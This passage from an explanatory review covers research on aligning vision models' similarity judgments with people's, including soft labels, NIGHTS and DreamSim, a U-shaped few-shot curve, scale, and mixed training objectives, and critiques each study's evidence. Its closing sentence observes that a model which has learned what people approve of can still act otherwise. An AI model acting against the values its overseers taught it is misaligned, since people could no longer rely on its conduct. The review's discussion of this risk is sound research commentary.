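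Researchers can also use fewer annotators by getting more information from each one. In 2022, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller asked 248 people to give probabilities for the possible categories instead of naming one. Networks trained on these labels performed about as well as those trained on earlier soft labels, and the new labels required far fewer annotators. Stating probabilities takes longer than clicking on a category, so total working time falls by less than the number of annotators does.

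### Which judgments to train on

AligNet's human judgments are mostly about what objects are. NIGHTS records finer visual comparisons, using about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. People saw a reference image and two variations, and chose the one that looked more like the reference. The researchers kept only triplets with unanimous answers, so the data contain almost no disagreement.

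Fu and colleagues used NIGHTS in 2023 to train DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity. Sundaram and colleagues then tested what else such training improves. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) recounts that the fine-tuned models were better at counting objects, finding other images of the same object and dividing an image into its parts. Sundaram and colleagues also found that the models did worse on some tasks that involve classifying natural photographs. This is plausible because NIGHTS judgments depend on features such as layout and pose, and two birds in the same pose can belong to different species.

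*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also separates coarse from fine similarity. Models that matched people's coarse judgments tended to have features that people could interpret more easily, but no such relationship was found for fine judgments. Judging from the reported p-values, the comparison covers only six models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship for fine judgments.

A small set of judgments may be enough to adapt a shared model to one person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts from DreamSim and re-weights its features for each of eight participants, using that person's judgments of 100 images. By the earlier estimate, one person would need about 140 hours to build a map of 1,000 images from scratch. Re-weighting avoids most of this work, but it can't capture a feature that matters to the person if the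 shared model lacks it.

### The U-shaped relationship

Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a U-shaped curve, in which models with either high or low agreement with people should learn better from few examples than models with agreement near 50%. They applied their formula for reversed answers to a teacher and a student who disagree on some share of "closer to" questions. The answers are useless if that share is 50%, but if it is 90%, the student can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

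One study compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, then tested how well each model classified new images after seeing between 1 and 80 examples per class. The models that agreed most and least with the human judgments both learned better than those in the middle. Models with higher agreement were also more robust to unusual photographs and changes in style, even after correcting for their accuracy on ImageNet.

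The theory doesn't explain the left side of the curve well. It requires models that disagree with people on more than half of the questions, but a model that answers at random disagrees on only half, and trained networks usually do better than that. ResNet50, for example, agreed with 75% of the comparisons in ImageNet-HSJ. Over the range where most real models lie, the theory predicts steady improvement as agreement rises. The researchers also tested for the U-shape by correlating performance with each model's squared distance from average agreement, but a steep rise among the best-aligned models could produce a positive correlation even if the worst-aligned ones had no advantage.

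This study also compares existing models, which differ in many ways besides their agreement with people. AligNet's control is better evidence about cause and effect, and it suggests that training on human judgments helps models only slightly in learning from few examples.

### Scale, training data and objective

Models might also become more human-like without new judgments if developers train them differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but did not consistently agree better with people's similarity judgments. Architecture had little effect, while the training data and the objective, meaning what the network learns to predict, mattered more. Networks trained on images paired with text, or on large and varied datasets, did better than those trained only on ImageNet. But the networks captured some subjects,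 such as food and animals, much better than others, such as sports equipment and royal objects.

In AligNet, the largest of three ViT networks gained more from the extra training than the smallest. Before that training, the smallest, with 22 million parameters, matched people best on THINGS (39.3%), and the largest, with 305 million, scored 34.8%, barely above chance. Afterwards, the largest was slightly ahead, at 60.8% against 59.4%. Its accuracy after ten examples per class rose by 8.3 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the smallest. Larger networks may therefore need suitable training data before their size helps.

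Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored 55.0% and 61.3% on coarse triplets, below the AligNet students, which have far fewer parameters. Google has since released several newer models, so these scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

Models may be able to learn the broad structure of human similarity without training on similarity judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes, derived automatically from raw pixels or from the representations of existing networks. The resulting models agreed with the THINGS similarities better than every other network in the comparison. This is surprising because earlier work had linked ImageNet's large number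 of classes to better agreement with people. The measure of agreement may explain part of the result. It correlates similarities across all pairs of objects, so, as with the language models' maps, a network scores well mainly by separating broad categories.

Studies of the training objective usually compare networks that differ in other ways too. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the objective. Their networks learn partly to name what a photograph shows (discriminative) and partly to model what photographs look like in general (generative). A number, α, sets the balance, from 0 for naming alone to 1 for modelling alone. They trained networks at eleven settings of α and compared them with people on six tests.

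The best setting for mixing the objectives was always between the extremes. It was 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an image as people do, about 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for matching the spread of answers in CIFAR-10H. On CIFAR-10H, the networks came closer to human uncertainty without training on soft labels. Mixing the objectives also made networks rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. The best mixed networks followed shape in almost 70% of images where the two conflicted, compared with about 96% for people.

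The claim that neither extreme is ever best is weaker than it sounds. A purely generative network never learns to name objects, so it was bound to do badly on tests that depend on naming, including CIFAR-10H and the test of shape against texture. Six settings picked at random from eleven would also all avoid both ends about 30% of the time, since (9/11)⁶ ≈ 0.30. More convincingly, most of the best settings were close together, at 0.5 or 0.6, and mixed networks did well even on the gloss and image-similarity tests, which don't require naming.

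### Values and conduct

All of these experiments use images, and none tests whether a model is honest, follows instructions or avoids harm. A network that groups photographs as people do could still be used for harmful purposes. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human-like models aren't necessarily fair, safe or robust, and may reproduce human errors and biases. Muttenthaler and colleagues also doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable.

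A model can also match people in its behaviour but not in which things it represents as similar, or the reverse. Ying and colleagues point out that a system might reach human-like judgments through representations quite unlike people's. Conversely, two people can agree about which actions are alike and still disagree about which are right. For example, both may consider eating meat and wearing leather similar, while one objects to both and the other to neither.

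Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths have studied the link with values more directly. They collected people's judgments of how similar various actions are and how acceptable each one is. In simulations, agents then learned from feedback which actions people approve of. Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's made fewer unacceptable choices while learning and generalised better to new actions. This fits the idea that shared representations make values easier to learn, but people still had to supply the values. The agents also only chose from a list of described actions, which is much simpler than working unsupervised for hours. In that setting, a model that has learned what people approve of can still do something else.
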